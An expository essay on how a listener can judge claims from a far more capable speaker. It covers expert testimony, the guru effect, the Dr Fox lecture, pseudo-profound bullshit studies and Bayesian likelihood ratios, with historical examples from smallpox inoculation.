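# Telling deep insight from plausible nonsense when the speaker is far more capable than the listener

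## Why a listener cannot simply check a more capable speaker

People believe most of what they believe on someone else's word. A patient accepts a doctor's diagnosis and a court accepts a pathologist's estimate of the time of death, though neither could redo the work. Philosophers call the study of this reliance the epistemology of testimony. One problem in the field is how a listener should decide whether to believe a speaker who knows much more and reasons better. The speaker's claim may be an insight, meaning that it is true and important but hard to grasp. It may also be nonsense, which here means that it sounds like an insight but is false or empty. The listener doesn't know enough to tell directly which it is.

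Louis XV of France died of smallpox on 10 May 1774. The disease reached the English county of Dorset the same year. Dairy workers in the region had long believed, correctly, that people who caught cowpox, a mild disease, never caught smallpox afterwards. So a farmer named Benjamin Jesty took his wife and two eldest sons to a farm where a cow had cowpox, scratched their arms with a darning needle and put matter from the cow's sores into the scratches. His sons were later exposed to smallpox and stayed well. In 1796 the physician Edward Jenner began the experiments that made vaccination famous.

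Suppose the king had offered a fortune for protection against smallpox. Jesty would have been competing with many healers, each with a remedy and a story about why it worked. He would have had little in his favour, since even his neighbours jeered at him and pelted him at market, and some feared that his family would turn into horned beasts. The king could have bought every remedy and still not have known which one to use. *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, gives a modern example. Someone may know how to turn a billion dollars into a cure for cancer within five years, but Jeff Bezos cannot pick that person out from the thousands who wrongly claim to know.

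Before vaccination, doctors already practised inoculation, which deliberately gave the patient a usually milder case of smallpox. *Fire with Fire*, a history of the practice, reports 1755 figures from London's Smallpox Hospital showing that about one in seven people who caught smallpox died, against one death in the hospital's 593 inoculations. (The two rates are not directly comparable, since a person who declines inoculation may never catch the disease, but the difference is large.) In 1756 the Duke of Orléans asked Louis XV for permission to inoculate his children, and the king would neither approve nor prohibit it. The operation on the duke's son went well, and the audience at the Opera cheered the family, but opposition still hardened. According to Hektoen International (2021), the Paris medical faculty fought long and bitterly over inoculation before grudgingly tolerating it in 1768.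 A layman in Paris who asked the country's most learned doctors whether inoculation was wise would have received contradictory answers.

### The problem from Plato to Goldman

In Plato's *Charmides*, translated by W. R. M. Lamb in 1927, Critias proposes that temperance is a "science of science", a knowledge of what one knows and does not know. Socrates asks how someone who knew only this could test a self-described doctor. He could not question the doctor about health, because that requires knowledge of medicine. But a doctor shows his knowledge only by speaking truly about disease and treating it rightly, and nobody without medical training can follow either. So only a doctor can tell a real doctor from a man who does not know but "pretends or thinks he does". Socrates adds that if people had a general art of recognising knowledge, they could give every task in a household or a city to someone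 who understood it, and they would live without error.

If Socrates is right that only a doctor can judge a doctor, a patient must either study medicine until he no longer needs the doctor or trust him without a test. The weak point in the argument is the step about treatment. Even if only a doctor can judge the reasoning behind a treatment, a patient needs no medical training to see that his fever has gone. He might have recovered anyway, but a long run of recoveries would be some evidence of the doctor's skill.

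In *Epistemic Dependence*, John Hardwig (1985) took it to be unavoidable that we trust experts without testing their claims, and argued that doing so is rational. A layman is the expert's "epistemic inferior" in the expert's own subject, but he can still have good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons for a claim. Hardwig held that this justifies believing the claim, even though it is not evidence that the claim is true. Anyone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with beliefs that Hardwig called "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested, and therefore irrational". *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, which quotes that passage, accepts much of Hardwig's account but disputes his claim about evidence. The objection looks sound, because if people with good reasons are right more often than people without them, then learning that a speaker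 has good reasons makes the claim more probable and is therefore evidence for it.

Hardwig went further in 1991 and described the layman's trust as blind. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objected to the word because it implies that no layperson could ever be rationally justified in trusting an expert. In one of his examples, a stranger in the street states a sophisticated mathematical proposition. The listener has much more reason to believe it if the stranger is a mathematics professor than if the stranger is a nine-year-old child, and can find out which without doing any mathematics. In another example, a man sits in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. He has some reason to believe what he hears until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Similarly, jurors did not see the crime, but they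 can learn whether an eyewitness was there and how good the witness's eyesight is.

Tyler Burge held that a person may accept what someone presents as true unless there are stronger reasons not to, and Richard Foley defended a similar view. Goldman points out that this default doesn't help when two experts contradict each other, because it favours both equally. He therefore concentrates on a novice who faces two rival experts and lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before the decision is due. A Parisian parent in the 1760s was in this position.

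Goldman defines an expert in a domain as someone who has many true beliefs about it and the skills to apply them successfully to new questions. Expertise is partly a comparison with other people, but it also requires a minimum level of knowledge, so in a field where nearly everyone is wrong, avoiding a few of the common errors does not make someone an expert. Reputation is not part of the definition, and Goldman uses "reputational expert" for someone whom many people believe to be an expert, whether or not they are right. Goldman also allows a weak sense of "expert", meaning someone who knows the published evidence and what opinions different people hold, but who may still be largely wrong about the field's main questions. To an outsider, such a person can sound exactly like an expert in the strong sense.

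Definitions of this sort have counterexamples. In a chapter also titled *Experts*, Grundmann describes Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a friend, a world-famous mathematician, who answers whatever he asks. Max can get as many true mathematical beliefs as he wants, but he is plainly not a mathematician. Grundmann therefore prefers to define an expert as someone who has more evidence than most people, reasons from it more reliably, and is competent enough as a result. But a listener mostly cares whether a source is worth believing, and Max is nearly as good a source as his friend for as long as the friend keeps answering, even though Max is not an expert.

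Grundmann counts the astronomer Ptolemy as an expert in his own time, although Ptolemy did not know that the earth goes round the sun. In Grundmann's view, the phrenologist Franz Gall was never an expert, because nobody can competently read a personality from the shape of a skull. So a real expert can hold a large false belief, and a confident specialist can work in a field that has no experts.

Checking an expert is hard in practice because much of the expert's case consists of statements that the listener cannot assess. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the field of expertise and the listener cannot judge its truth from personal knowledge. An exoteric statement lies outside the field, and the listener may be able to judge it, either when the speaker makes it or later. Some esoteric statements use terms that the listener does not understand. Others are easier to overlook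 because the listener understands them but still cannot assess them. Anyone in Dorset could understand the sentence "cowpox protects against smallpox". An outsider could not assess it in 1774, but a neighbour who watched the Jesty boys come through later outbreaks unharmed could begin to.

Goldman then lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between rival experts, without claiming that the list is complete:

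- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
- agreement from other putative experts
- appraisals by "meta-experts", including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records, meaning their past claims and how those turned out

### Three kinds of nonsense and two ways to go wrong

Plato's phrase about the man who "pretends or thinks he does" know distinguishes two kinds of speaker that listeners tend to confuse. One honestly believes a false claim. Georgian England had many quacks of this kind. History Today's *Quack Medicine in Georgian England* describes some of the best known, including James Graham and Ebenezer Sibly, as "fanatics not frauds" who had enormous faith in their own cures. The other is a deceiver, who knows or suspects that the claim is false but wants the listener to believe it.

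Another possibility is what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit", which is speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. A liar has to pay attention to the truth in order to mislead people about it. A bullshitter just says whatever suits the occasion, so some of what he says will be true by accident.

The distinction matters because each kind of nonsense gets past different defences. Watching for signs of lying won't expose the honest crank, who is as sincere as any discoverer and has often given up as much for his idea. Asking who profits can expose some deceivers, but it does little against a person who sincerely believes in what he sells. A speaker who is indifferent to the truth may give himself away when the talk turns to a subject the listener knows, because he goes on with the same ease and gets things wrong. A capable deceiver is harder to catch this way, because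 he can limit his falsehoods to subjects the listener can't check.

A listener can err by accepting nonsense or by rejecting an insight. Warnings about quacks and swindlers concern the first error, which tends to leave a visible victim. The second usually goes unnoticed, because nobody learns what they turned down. An exception came in March 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game looked so odd that commentators first took it for an error, but it was a strong move, and AlphaGo won the game. The commentators had not been careless, because most moves that look wrong to a strong player are wrong. In the fourth game, AlphaGo again played moves that looked like blunders, but these were in fact blunders, and Lee won.

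A listener can always avoid one mistake, believing nonsense or dismissing insight, by making the other. If only one claim in a hundred is an insight, someone who believes nothing will be right 99 times out of 100 but miss everything worth hearing. Suspending judgement doesn't help when the listener has to act. A parent who can't decide whether to inoculate a child leaves the child uninoculated, just as if the parent had decided against it.

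### How much a sign is worth

Since the listener cannot inspect the claim itself, he looks for signs: a confident manner, a university post, a prediction that came true. How much a sign is worth depends on two frequencies, how often it accompanies insight and how often it accompanies nonsense. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

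odds of insight after the sign = odds of insight before the sign × likelihood ratio

A sign supports a claim only to the extent that its ratio exceeds 1. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

If 1% of the claims in some setting are insights, the odds that a claim is an insight start at 1 to 99. Out of 10,000 claims, 100 are insights and 9,900 are nonsense. A 1% share would be too high for the crowd of healers at a king's gate and much too low for a family doctor. The table shows three signs, each of which appears with 90% of insights.

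| Share of nonsense that shows the sign | Likelihood ratio | Insights with the sign | Nonsense with the sign | Chance that a claim with the sign is insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 90 | 8,910 | 1% |
| 45% | 2 | 90 | 4,455 | about 2% |
| 1.8% | 50 | 90 | about 178 | about 34% |

The third column is the same in every row, so the whole difference between a worthless sign and a powerful one comes from how often nonsense shows it. People easily forget this half of the comparison. A listener who thinks "a real discovery would sound just like this" has considered only the insights. Even if every real discovery does sound like this, that is no evidence when every false one sounds the same.

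Even the strong sign in the bottom row leaves the claim more likely to be nonsense than insight. Starting from 1%, only a sign with a ratio above 99 raises the chance past one half. Weak signs can add up, because the ratios of independent signs multiply. Seven independent signs with a ratio of 2 each give a combined ratio of 128, which raises 1% to about 56%. But independence is a strong assumption. A polished manner, a technical vocabulary and a quick answer to every question may all come from the same expensive education, in which case a listener who counts them as three independent signs overstates the evidence.

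### What a wider gap in capability changes

People consult a more capable speaker because that speaker knows more. Among honest speakers, more of a capable speaker's claims are true, so the listener can reasonably start from better odds than 1 to 99. But capability only makes the speaker more likely to know the answer. The speaker may still not give it, and the listener becomes less able to find out as the gap in capability widens.

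One reason is that the listener can check fewer steps of a more capable speaker's argument. Suppose an argument has twenty steps, and the nonsense version contains one false step at a random place. A listener who can check fifteen steps will miss the false one a quarter of the time. Insight always passes, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises a 1% chance that the argument is insight to about 4%. A listener who can check only two steps will miss the false one nine times in ten, so the ratio falls to about 1.1 and the chance stays close to 1%.

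These figures overstate how well the listener can tell insight from nonsense. They hold only if he never misjudges a step he checks, but a listener far below the speaker's level will sometimes see a mistake where there is none, as the commentators did with move 37. True arguments then fail the check as well, and the ratio drops further. The figures also hold only if the false step falls at random. A speaker who knows which two steps the listener can follow will put the error in one of the other eighteen, and then insight and nonsense pass equally often.

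The other reason is imitation. A sign with a high likelihood ratio is worth faking, and a more capable speaker can fake more of these signs. Suppose that the sign with a ratio of 50 used to appear with 1.8% of nonsense, and that speakers of nonsense learn to produce it 30% of the time. Its ratio falls to 3, and a claim that shows it now has about a 3% chance of being insight, down from 34%. Real insights look the same as before, and a listener who learned the sign's value from less skilful speakers has no easy way to notice the change.

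Some signs that a speaker is right are harder to fake because a speaker who is wrong could produce them only at great risk, or not at all. In 1805 Jesty went to London to give evidence to a medical institution about the cowpox inoculations he had performed in 1774. His eldest son agreed to let the doctors inoculate him with smallpox to show that he was still immune. A fraud could have shown the same confidence as Jesty and worn better clothes. But to offer the same test, he would have needed a son who was immune for some other reason, or one whose life he was willing to risk.

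## Why obscure claims, and very clear ones, can seem deep

A listener notices how a claim sounds before he can work out whether it is true. Many people take difficult language as a sign of deep thought, while others take plain language as a sign that the speaker understands the subject. Both habits are partly reasonable, since hard ideas are often hard to read about and people who understand a subject can often explain it plainly. But in experiments, readers have found depth in meaningless sentences and have also thought less of writers who used long words.

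### The guru effect

Readers normally see obscurity as a fault. If they can't follow an instruction manual, they blame whoever wrote it. *The Guru Effect* (Sperber, 2010) tries to explain why readers treat intellectual gurus differently and so often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". Sperber's explanation combines how people interpret what others say with how they decide whom to trust.

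Suppose a student is reading a philosopher whom her teachers admire and comes to a sentence she can't understand. People usually assume that a speaker has something to say that is worth working out, and she expects even more of this author. So she rejects readings that would make the sentence trivial or false, because a great thinker would hardly have meant those, and settles on one that seems worthy of him. She then credits him with this reading, although she supplied much of it herself. If she finds none, she can still suppose that the thought was too deep for plain words. Either way, her effort seems to confirm that he is deep, so she trusts him more and works even harder on the next obscure sentence.

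Her mistake is to count the result as evidence. Finding a worthy reading supports the author only if she would have been less likely to find one in an empty sentence, and a reader who rejects every unflattering interpretation can find a worthy one in almost anything. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, recall an old demonstration of how much meaning readers can supply. In a study published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test and a week later handed each of them a supposedly personal sketch. Everyone received the same 13 vague statements, which Forer had taken from a newsstand astrology book. Every student accepted at least eight of them.

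Sperber argues that appreciation of an obscure book can become self-reinforcing once many people are involved. A student working alone might eventually give up. But if she sees other intelligent people spending years on the book, she infers that it must be worth the effort, and her persistence then encourages the next student. Admirers also publish interpretations, so newcomers no longer have to find a worthwhile one themselves. Readers who find nothing in the book mostly leave without writing about it, so those who remain are mostly people who found something. Each of them can take confidence from the others, even if none ever had good evidence that the book was deep.

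### The incomprehensibility bluff

A speaker without a reputation can benefit from a similar process, sometimes called the incomprehensibility bluff. When listeners can't follow a talk, the idea may be too hard for them, the speaker may be explaining it badly, or the talk may make no sense. Self-doubt inclines them to assume the idea is too hard. Good manners keep them from saying that it makes no sense, which is ruder than disagreeing. So they nod, and each listener sees the others nodding and concludes that he is the only one who is lost.

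The speaker sees the nods too, and can take them as flattering proof that the audience understood him, and therefore that there was something to understand. A bluff doesn't have to be deliberate. Scientific American's *The True Meaning of BS*, a column by the sceptic Michael Shermer, gives an example from a 2010 debate at the California Institute of Technology. The spiritual writer Deepak Chopra defined consciousness as "a superposition of possibilities", and the physicist Leonard Mlodinow replied that he knew what each of the words meant but still didn't think he knew what Chopra was saying. Shermer, who had once called Chopra's language "woo-woo nonsense", reports after getting to know him that Chopra sincerely believes that quantum physics explains consciousness and isn't trying to obscure anything. Mlodinow risked little by admitting his confusion, because nobody would suspect a physicist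 of not knowing what a superposition is, but most of the audience would have risked looking ignorant.

The best-known test of whether an audience will see through an empty talk dates from 1973. Knight (1977), in *The Dr. Fox Effect*, describes how Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired a distinguished-looking actor to lecture as Dr Myron L. Fox on mathematical game theory in medical education. They filled the lecture with contradictions, errors of logic and references to unrelated topics, and prepared equally empty answers for question time. The actor delivered it with jokes, visual aids and a warm smile. According to the statistics magazine *Significance*, the psychiatrists and psychologists who heard him at a training conference believed he had studied under John von Neumann, a founder of game theory. All three groups that evaluated the lecture gave more favourable responses than unfavourable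 ones, and nobody recognised it as nonsense.

All three groups heard nonsense, so the experiment can't show whether they would have preferred a sensible lecture delivered equally well. In 1976, Williams and Ware addressed this with lectures that varied in how much content they covered and how expressively the lecturer spoke. Knight reports that students who heard a flat delivery were significantly less satisfied when the lecture had little content. When the delivery was expressive, students' ratings didn't reflect how much the lecture covered or how much they had learned. Their satisfaction was therefore some evidence of content when the delivery was flat, but hardly any when it was expressive.

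### Nonsense that impressed readers

Dr Fox's charm may have impressed his audience more than his obscurity did. Pennycook and colleagues tested the words without a speaker. They used sentences from two websites that randomly combine impressive words into grammatical sentences. One of the sites draws on words from Chopra's Twitter posts. In the first of four studies, 279 students at the University of Waterloo rated ten of these sentences from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"). The mean rating was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. About 27% of the students gave an average rating above 3, and only 18% gave one below 2.

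The third and fourth studies, with 114 and 232 participants recruited online, added meaningful sentences for comparison.

| Kind of sentence | Example | Mean rating, third study | Mean rating, fourth study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressive nonsense | "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" | 2.72 | 2.29 |
| Motivational quotation | "A wet person does not fear the rain" | 3.05 | 3.13 |
| Plain fact | "Newborn babies require constant attention" | 1.44 | not used |

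(The nonsense in the third study included ten vague posts by Chopra himself. The researchers combined these with the random sentences because people who rated one set highly nearly always rated the other highly too.)

On average, participants rated the quotations above the nonsense, but in the third study the difference was only 0.33 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations. They rated the nonsense 1.28 points above the plain facts. In the fourth study, the gap between quotations and nonsense grew to about one standard deviation.

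People who did well on reasoning tests gave the nonsense lower ratings. This could mean that they were better at detecting it, or only that they gave lower ratings to everything. Pennycook and colleagues looked at the difference between each person's ratings of quotations and of nonsense. Its correlation with reasoning was 0.23 in the third study and 0.10 in the fourth, and the second figure was not statistically significant. Careful thinkers seem to be slightly better at distinguishing the two.

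These ratings probably exaggerate how gullible people are. Four of the five possible answers meant that a sentence was at least somewhat profound, and Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that participants may assume sentences in a psychology study are meant to convey something. A person can also find a sentence profound without acting on it. Motivational quotations are weak examples of real insight, so the studies don't measure how readers would compare nonsense with a difficult scientific truth.

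In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested more educated readers on more serious material. He recruited 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees and showed them the abstracts of two published papers, one on food sharing among foragers and one on the job prospects of former prisoners. To one abstract, chosen at random, he added a sentence presenting a mathematical model. He had adapted the equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and its symbols referred to nothing in the abstract. The participants rated the quality of each piece of research from 0 to 100.

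The equation added 4.7 points on average, a small effect given how widely the advantage varied from person to person (the standard deviation was 21 points). The effect also depended on what people had studied. The 69 participants with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated the abstract with the equation 1.3 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. The 84 from the humanities and social sciences rated it 6.6 points higher, and the 31 from other fields, such as education, rated it 13.9 points higher. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

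Eriksson cautions that people in different fields may differ in more than mathematical training. But he points to a similar experiment from 2008, in which Weisberg and colleagues added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological findings. The additions made the explanations more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists. In both experiments, the irrelevant material impressed people who didn't know enough to see that it was irrelevant, and a listener facing a far more capable speaker will often be in the same position.

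### Long words that backfired

*Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) reports that 86% of 110 Stanford undergraduates surveyed admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. Oppenheimer's experiments suggest that this tactic fails.

In Oppenheimer's first experiment, 71 students each read an excerpt from an application to study English literature and decided whether to admit the applicant. Some read the original. Others read a moderately complex version, in which he had replaced every third noun, verb and adjective with the longest suitable entry in a thesaurus, or a highly complex version, in which he had replaced all of them. On a scale from −7 for a confident rejection to +7 for a confident acceptance, the originals averaged 0.67, the moderately complex versions −0.17 and the highly complex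 versions −2.1.

Replacing words by rule can produce clumsy prose, and readers may have been reacting to that. So Oppenheimer also ran the procedure in reverse, replacing long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with shorter ones. The 85 readers in this experiment rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7 when they saw the simplified version and 4.26 when they saw the original, the opposite of what we would expect if replacing words by rule had itself lowered the ratings.

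Oppenheimer reports a p-value below 0.05 for the main comparison in the first experiment, but the standard calculation gives about 0.09, so the evidence is weaker than reported. A p-value of 0.09 means that differences at least this large would arise about 9% of the time if complexity had no effect. The result still deserves some weight, because the simpler wording also received higher ratings in the experiment with the dissertation abstract and in one with translations of Descartes.

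Trust might explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Pennycook and colleagues and of Eriksson. Sperber's account starts with a reader who already admires the author, and readers have no reason to admire an anonymous applicant. But the Descartes experiment counts against this explanation. Oppenheimer gave 39 students one of two translations of the same paragraph, one plainer than the other, and told half of them that Descartes was the author. The name raised ratings of the author's intelligence by more than a point and a half, but the plainer translation still got higher ratings, by 6.5 to 5.6 with the name and by 4.7 to 4.0 without it. With about ten readers in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of trust, but it gives no sign that readers rate difficult writing above plain writing when the author is famous.

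A better explanation is that the effect of difficulty depends on what the reader blames for it. A personal statement is about something ordinary, so a reader who struggles with it can see that the wording is at fault. The random sentences had no ordinary content, so a reader could suppose that the difficulty came from the idea. Eriksson's equation left the rest of the abstract as readable as before, and a reader who didn't understand the equation could blame his own lack of mathematics. Oppenheimer's final experiment gives this explanation some support. When a text was hard to read for an obvious reason unrelated to the author, people stopped holding the difficulty against the author and even overcorrected in the author's favour.

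None of these experiments tested the explanation directly by varying the difficulty of the idea separately from the difficulty of the wording. If the explanation is right, obscurity helps a speaker most when the listener knows least about the subject, because that listener is least able to tell a hard idea from a badly expressed one.

### Do real experts speak simply?

Because obscurity is easy to abuse, a listener might adopt the opposite rule and trust people who speak simply. Defenders of this rule argue that someone who really understands a subject knows which details matter and can leave out the rest. They add that falsehoods tend to fit together badly, which makes them hard to follow. They sometimes describe learning as a hill, because a subject looks simple to a beginner, complicated to someone who has studied it for a while, and simple again to someone who has mastered it.

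The picture of the hill also shows a flaw in the rule. If beginners and masters both find the subject simple, both will speak simply about it, and an outsider can't tell them apart that way. Many experts also explain badly, because explaining is a separate skill, and specialists use technical terms among themselves to save time. Oppenheimer's readers may also have drawn the wrong conclusion. He cites research by Pennebaker and King in which students who used more long words in their assignments had higher exam grades and admission-test scores. In ordinary student writing, long words may therefore weakly indicate ability, even though readers penalise needless complexity.

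Some deep claims are also hard to state simply. Physicists can fire electrons one at a time at a barrier with two narrow slits. At certain places on the screen behind it, electrons arrive when either slit is open alone, but none arrive when both are open. The popular account that each electron goes through both slits at once is easy to grasp, but it doesn't explain why opening a second slit should stop electrons from reaching those places.

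Quantum theory does explain it, but the explanation needs an unfamiliar idea. The theory assigns each route a number called an amplitude, which can be negative, and the chance of arrival is the square of the sum of the amplitudes. If the amplitudes at some place are 0.1 and −0.1, each slit alone gives a chance of 0.01, but together they give (0.1 − 0.1)², which is zero. Physicists call this adding of amplitudes superposition. Chopra used the same word in his definition of consciousness, and an outsider who heard both uses would have trouble telling from the sound which speaker meant something exact. A listener who trusted only simple statements would prefer the popular account to the correct one.

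The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) that people can't investigate every question forever, so they often treat a feeling of clarity as a signal that they have done enough. Someone who understands a subject can sort new cases quickly, see connections, produce explanations and pass them on to other people. Anyone who wants to spread a false system of ideas can design it to give people the same sense of ease. They have an advantage over an honest teacher, because they don't have to make the system fit the facts.

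Nguyen's examples include conspiracy theories. A believer can explain a bank failure, an epidemic and a lost election within minutes by asking how each served the conspirators. The explanations come easily, so the believer feels that he understands the world and stops looking before he finds the flaws. Psychologists have found a milder effect in earlier research cited by Oppenheimer, where people were more likely to judge a single statement true when it was easier to process.

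When a claim is clear, a listener can see what it rules out and has a better chance of noticing if it is wrong. But this helps only a listener who examines the claim. Someone who accepts it because it is clear is relying on the feeling of understanding instead of checking the claim.

### When the speaker controls the style

Dubourg et al. (2025) found that even people who know little about a topic can infer how much someone else knows about it from a single thing that person knows. A man who can name a minor character in a long novel has probably read it, and a listener who hasn't read it can guess this. But someone who knows the novel may still be wrong, or lie, about what it means.

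A fluent explanation can likewise reflect the speaker's intelligence and still be meaningless. *Bullshit and Intelligence* (2021) describes two studies, with 1,017 participants in total, in which people tried to write convincing explanations of concepts, some of them invented, such as "declarative fraction". Those who wrote more convincing explanations scored higher on tests of vocabulary and abstract reasoning, and in the second study other people also judged them to be more intelligent. Those judgments had some basis, but even the most convincing explanations of "declarative fraction" were empty, because the term means nothing.

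Style is also one of the easiest signs to imitate. Suppose speakers who give no thought to style express 60% of insights plainly but only 30% of nonsense. Plain speech then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of insight. That ratio falls to 1 if every speaker learns that listeners reward plainness and so always speaks plainly.

The ratio can fall below 1, because people with a good case may not bother with presentation. If half of the people who speak nonsense adopt the plain style and nobody else changes, plain speech accompanies 60% of insights and 65% of nonsense, so plain speech counts slightly against a claim. The same arithmetic applies to technical language, modest hedging or any other style that listeners come to like. A language model can rewrite a claim as a proverb, a journal abstract or a friendly explanation within seconds, and an error in the claim can remain in every version.

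A listener can still learn something from a speaker's style when the speaker slips. People who have learned a field's vocabulary without understanding it often misuse terms, and a listener with moderate knowledge may notice. A more capable speaker makes fewer of these mistakes, and a far less capable listener will miss most of the rest.

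## Judging the speaker's argument

A listener who learns little from how a claim sounds can ask the speaker to argue for it. The listener can then try to check whether the premises are true and whether the conclusion follows from them. It should also be harder to argue well for a false claim than for a true one, because the facts contradict it. But asking for an argument helps only if the listener can tell good arguments from bad ones, which is hardest when the speaker is far more capable.

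### Two routes from an argument to belief

Goldman describes two ways an argument can give a listener good reason to believe its conclusion. In direct argumentative justification, the listener has good reason to believe the premises and to think that they strongly support the conclusion. In indirect argumentative justification, the listener uses the way the speaker argues to infer how much the speaker knows, and then infers that someone who knows that much is probably right.

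A listener can judge an argument directly when it stays within what he knows. Suppose a mechanic says that a car won't start because its battery is flat, and points out that the headlights don't work either. The driver can see that the headlights are out and knows that they run off the battery, so he doesn't need to take much on trust.

Listeners mostly can't judge an expert's argument for an esoteric claim. They usually lack some of the expert's premises, can't judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion, and don't know what objections other experts would raise. A Parisian parent in the 1760s might have heard that inoculation killed far fewer patients than smallpox did at London's Smallpox Hospital. To assess that argument, he would have needed to know whether the hospital's figures were honest and whether its patients resembled his own child. He would also have needed to know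 that inoculated people could infect their neighbours, because otherwise he might have thought the argument complete.

For the indirect route, Goldman imagines two experts debating in front of a novice. The first expert rebuts every piece of evidence the second offers, but the second never rebuts the first. The novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are true, but he can notice that only one side had answers. Goldman thinks he may reasonably take this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first expert knows more. Quick and smooth replies may also suggest that a speaker has thought about the objections before. Goldman considers this much weaker evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can reply smoothly without knowing more. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that a witness's manner is least trustworthy where people pay well for a good manner,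 as they do in the courts.

The indirect route infers expertise from debate performance, then truth from expertise, and the evidence gets weaker at each step. Suppose the better performer in a debate is the greater expert 70% of the time, and the greater expert is right in 70% of disagreements. If performance has no other connection with the truth, the better performer is right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of debates. The second product covers debates in which the lesser expert performs better and is right. If coaching becomes so common that performance no longer depends on expertise, the first 70% and the final 58% both fall to 50%.

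Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks that debate performance is of little use when both sides have prepared. A debate exposes people who hardly know the subject or argue badly, but in a dispute such as the one over climate change, both sides can field speakers whose replies sound convincing to a layperson. Levy expects a well-prepared debater to outperform a real expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater. That may be too strong, but even a milder version would make the better performance a sign of less expertise. If the better performer were the greater expert in only 30% of debates, he would be right in 42% of them, and the listener would do better to side with the worse performer.

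### When false arguments convince as often as true ones

Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, starts from a friend's complaint that many people lack the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend thought that anyone who meets a valid argument should accept its conclusion, however unpopular or inconvenient. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later he decided that this would be a terrible idea. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

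1. A good arguer can defeat a poor one whichever side he takes. Alexander thinks he could easily out-argue an average uneducated person, so he could talk that person into false beliefs.
2. On some subjects, other people have the same advantage over Alexander, because they have spent years perfecting their case.
3. On those subjects, false arguments convince him about as often as true ones.
4. So when an argument on one of those subjects convinces him, this is no evidence that its conclusion is true, and he should keep the opinion he had before.

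Psychologists use "learned helplessness" for the state of people or animals that have stopped trying because nothing they did before made a difference. Alexander's version is a deliberate choice to stop trying to judge arguments in fields where he has found that he can't.

The fourth step follows from the third because being convinced then has a likelihood ratio of 1. The argument adds no evidence for or against the conclusion, so a listener who already had good reason to trust the speaker still has that reason.

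Alexander supports the third step, the one that needs evidence, with his own experience. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, whose popular books rewrote the history of the ancient world, and found his case overwhelming. He then found the critics' rebuttals overwhelming, and after that the replies to the rebuttals. Other fringe historians convinced him too, although their theories contradicted one another.

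If true and false arguments convince a listener equally often, they also fail to convince him equally often, so his failure to be convinced isn't evidence against a claim. If he dismisses convincing arguments because he is easily fooled, but still treats unconvincing ones as refuted, he is being inconsistent in a way that protects whatever he already believes.

The policy blocks true and important arguments along with false ones. Where the ratio is 1, the listener could not have picked out the true ones anyway, but the loss matters more where the ratio is somewhat above 1. With a ratio of 2, a convincing argument raises the chance of an insight from 1% to about 2%, which is far too low for belief but may be enough to justify an easy test. A Dorset landowner who gave cowpox a 2% chance of preventing smallpox had good reason to ask which dairymaids had escaped the last outbreak, but he would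 not have known what to ask if he had refused to hear the argument.

Alexander later described the harm that refusing to argue can do. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*, he recalls that he once believed in Atlantis. The sceptics he read said that believers were stupid and that conspiracy theories are always wrong, but never explained the giant underwater pyramids that had impressed him. He gave up the belief after studying some history and learning enough geology to see how natural processes can produce rocks that look artificial. Arguments about the rocks would have helped him more than advice to ignore arguments. But he could judge those arguments only after learning some geology, and few listeners have time to learn enough about every subject.

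A listener also needs a rule for when to apply the policy. Nobody should ignore all arguments, since most everyday ones concern things that people can check, such as whether a car's headlights work. To decide whether to apply the policy in a field, he has to know how often false arguments in that field convince him. He can count these mistakes directly only in fields where he later learns the right answers, and he has less need of the policy there.

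Alexander's experience with the fringe historians suggests a partial solution. If five incompatible theories each convince a listener, he can tell that at least four of them are false without knowing any ancient history. He can therefore test himself by reading the best case for several rival views before making up his mind. The test can show that false arguments often convince him, but not whether true ones convince him even more often. It also works only if he looks for the best cases, and people may be tempted to say they can't judge an argument just when they dislike its conclusion.

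### Should novices stop trying?

Someone who ignores arguments keeps his earlier opinions, so how reliable they are depends on where they came from. Levy reaches a similar point with a different argument. He accepts that Goldman's five kinds of evidence distinguish better experts from worse ones, and that people already use them. But he thinks novices can't use them as Goldman hoped, as independent support for trusting one side of a dispute over the other.

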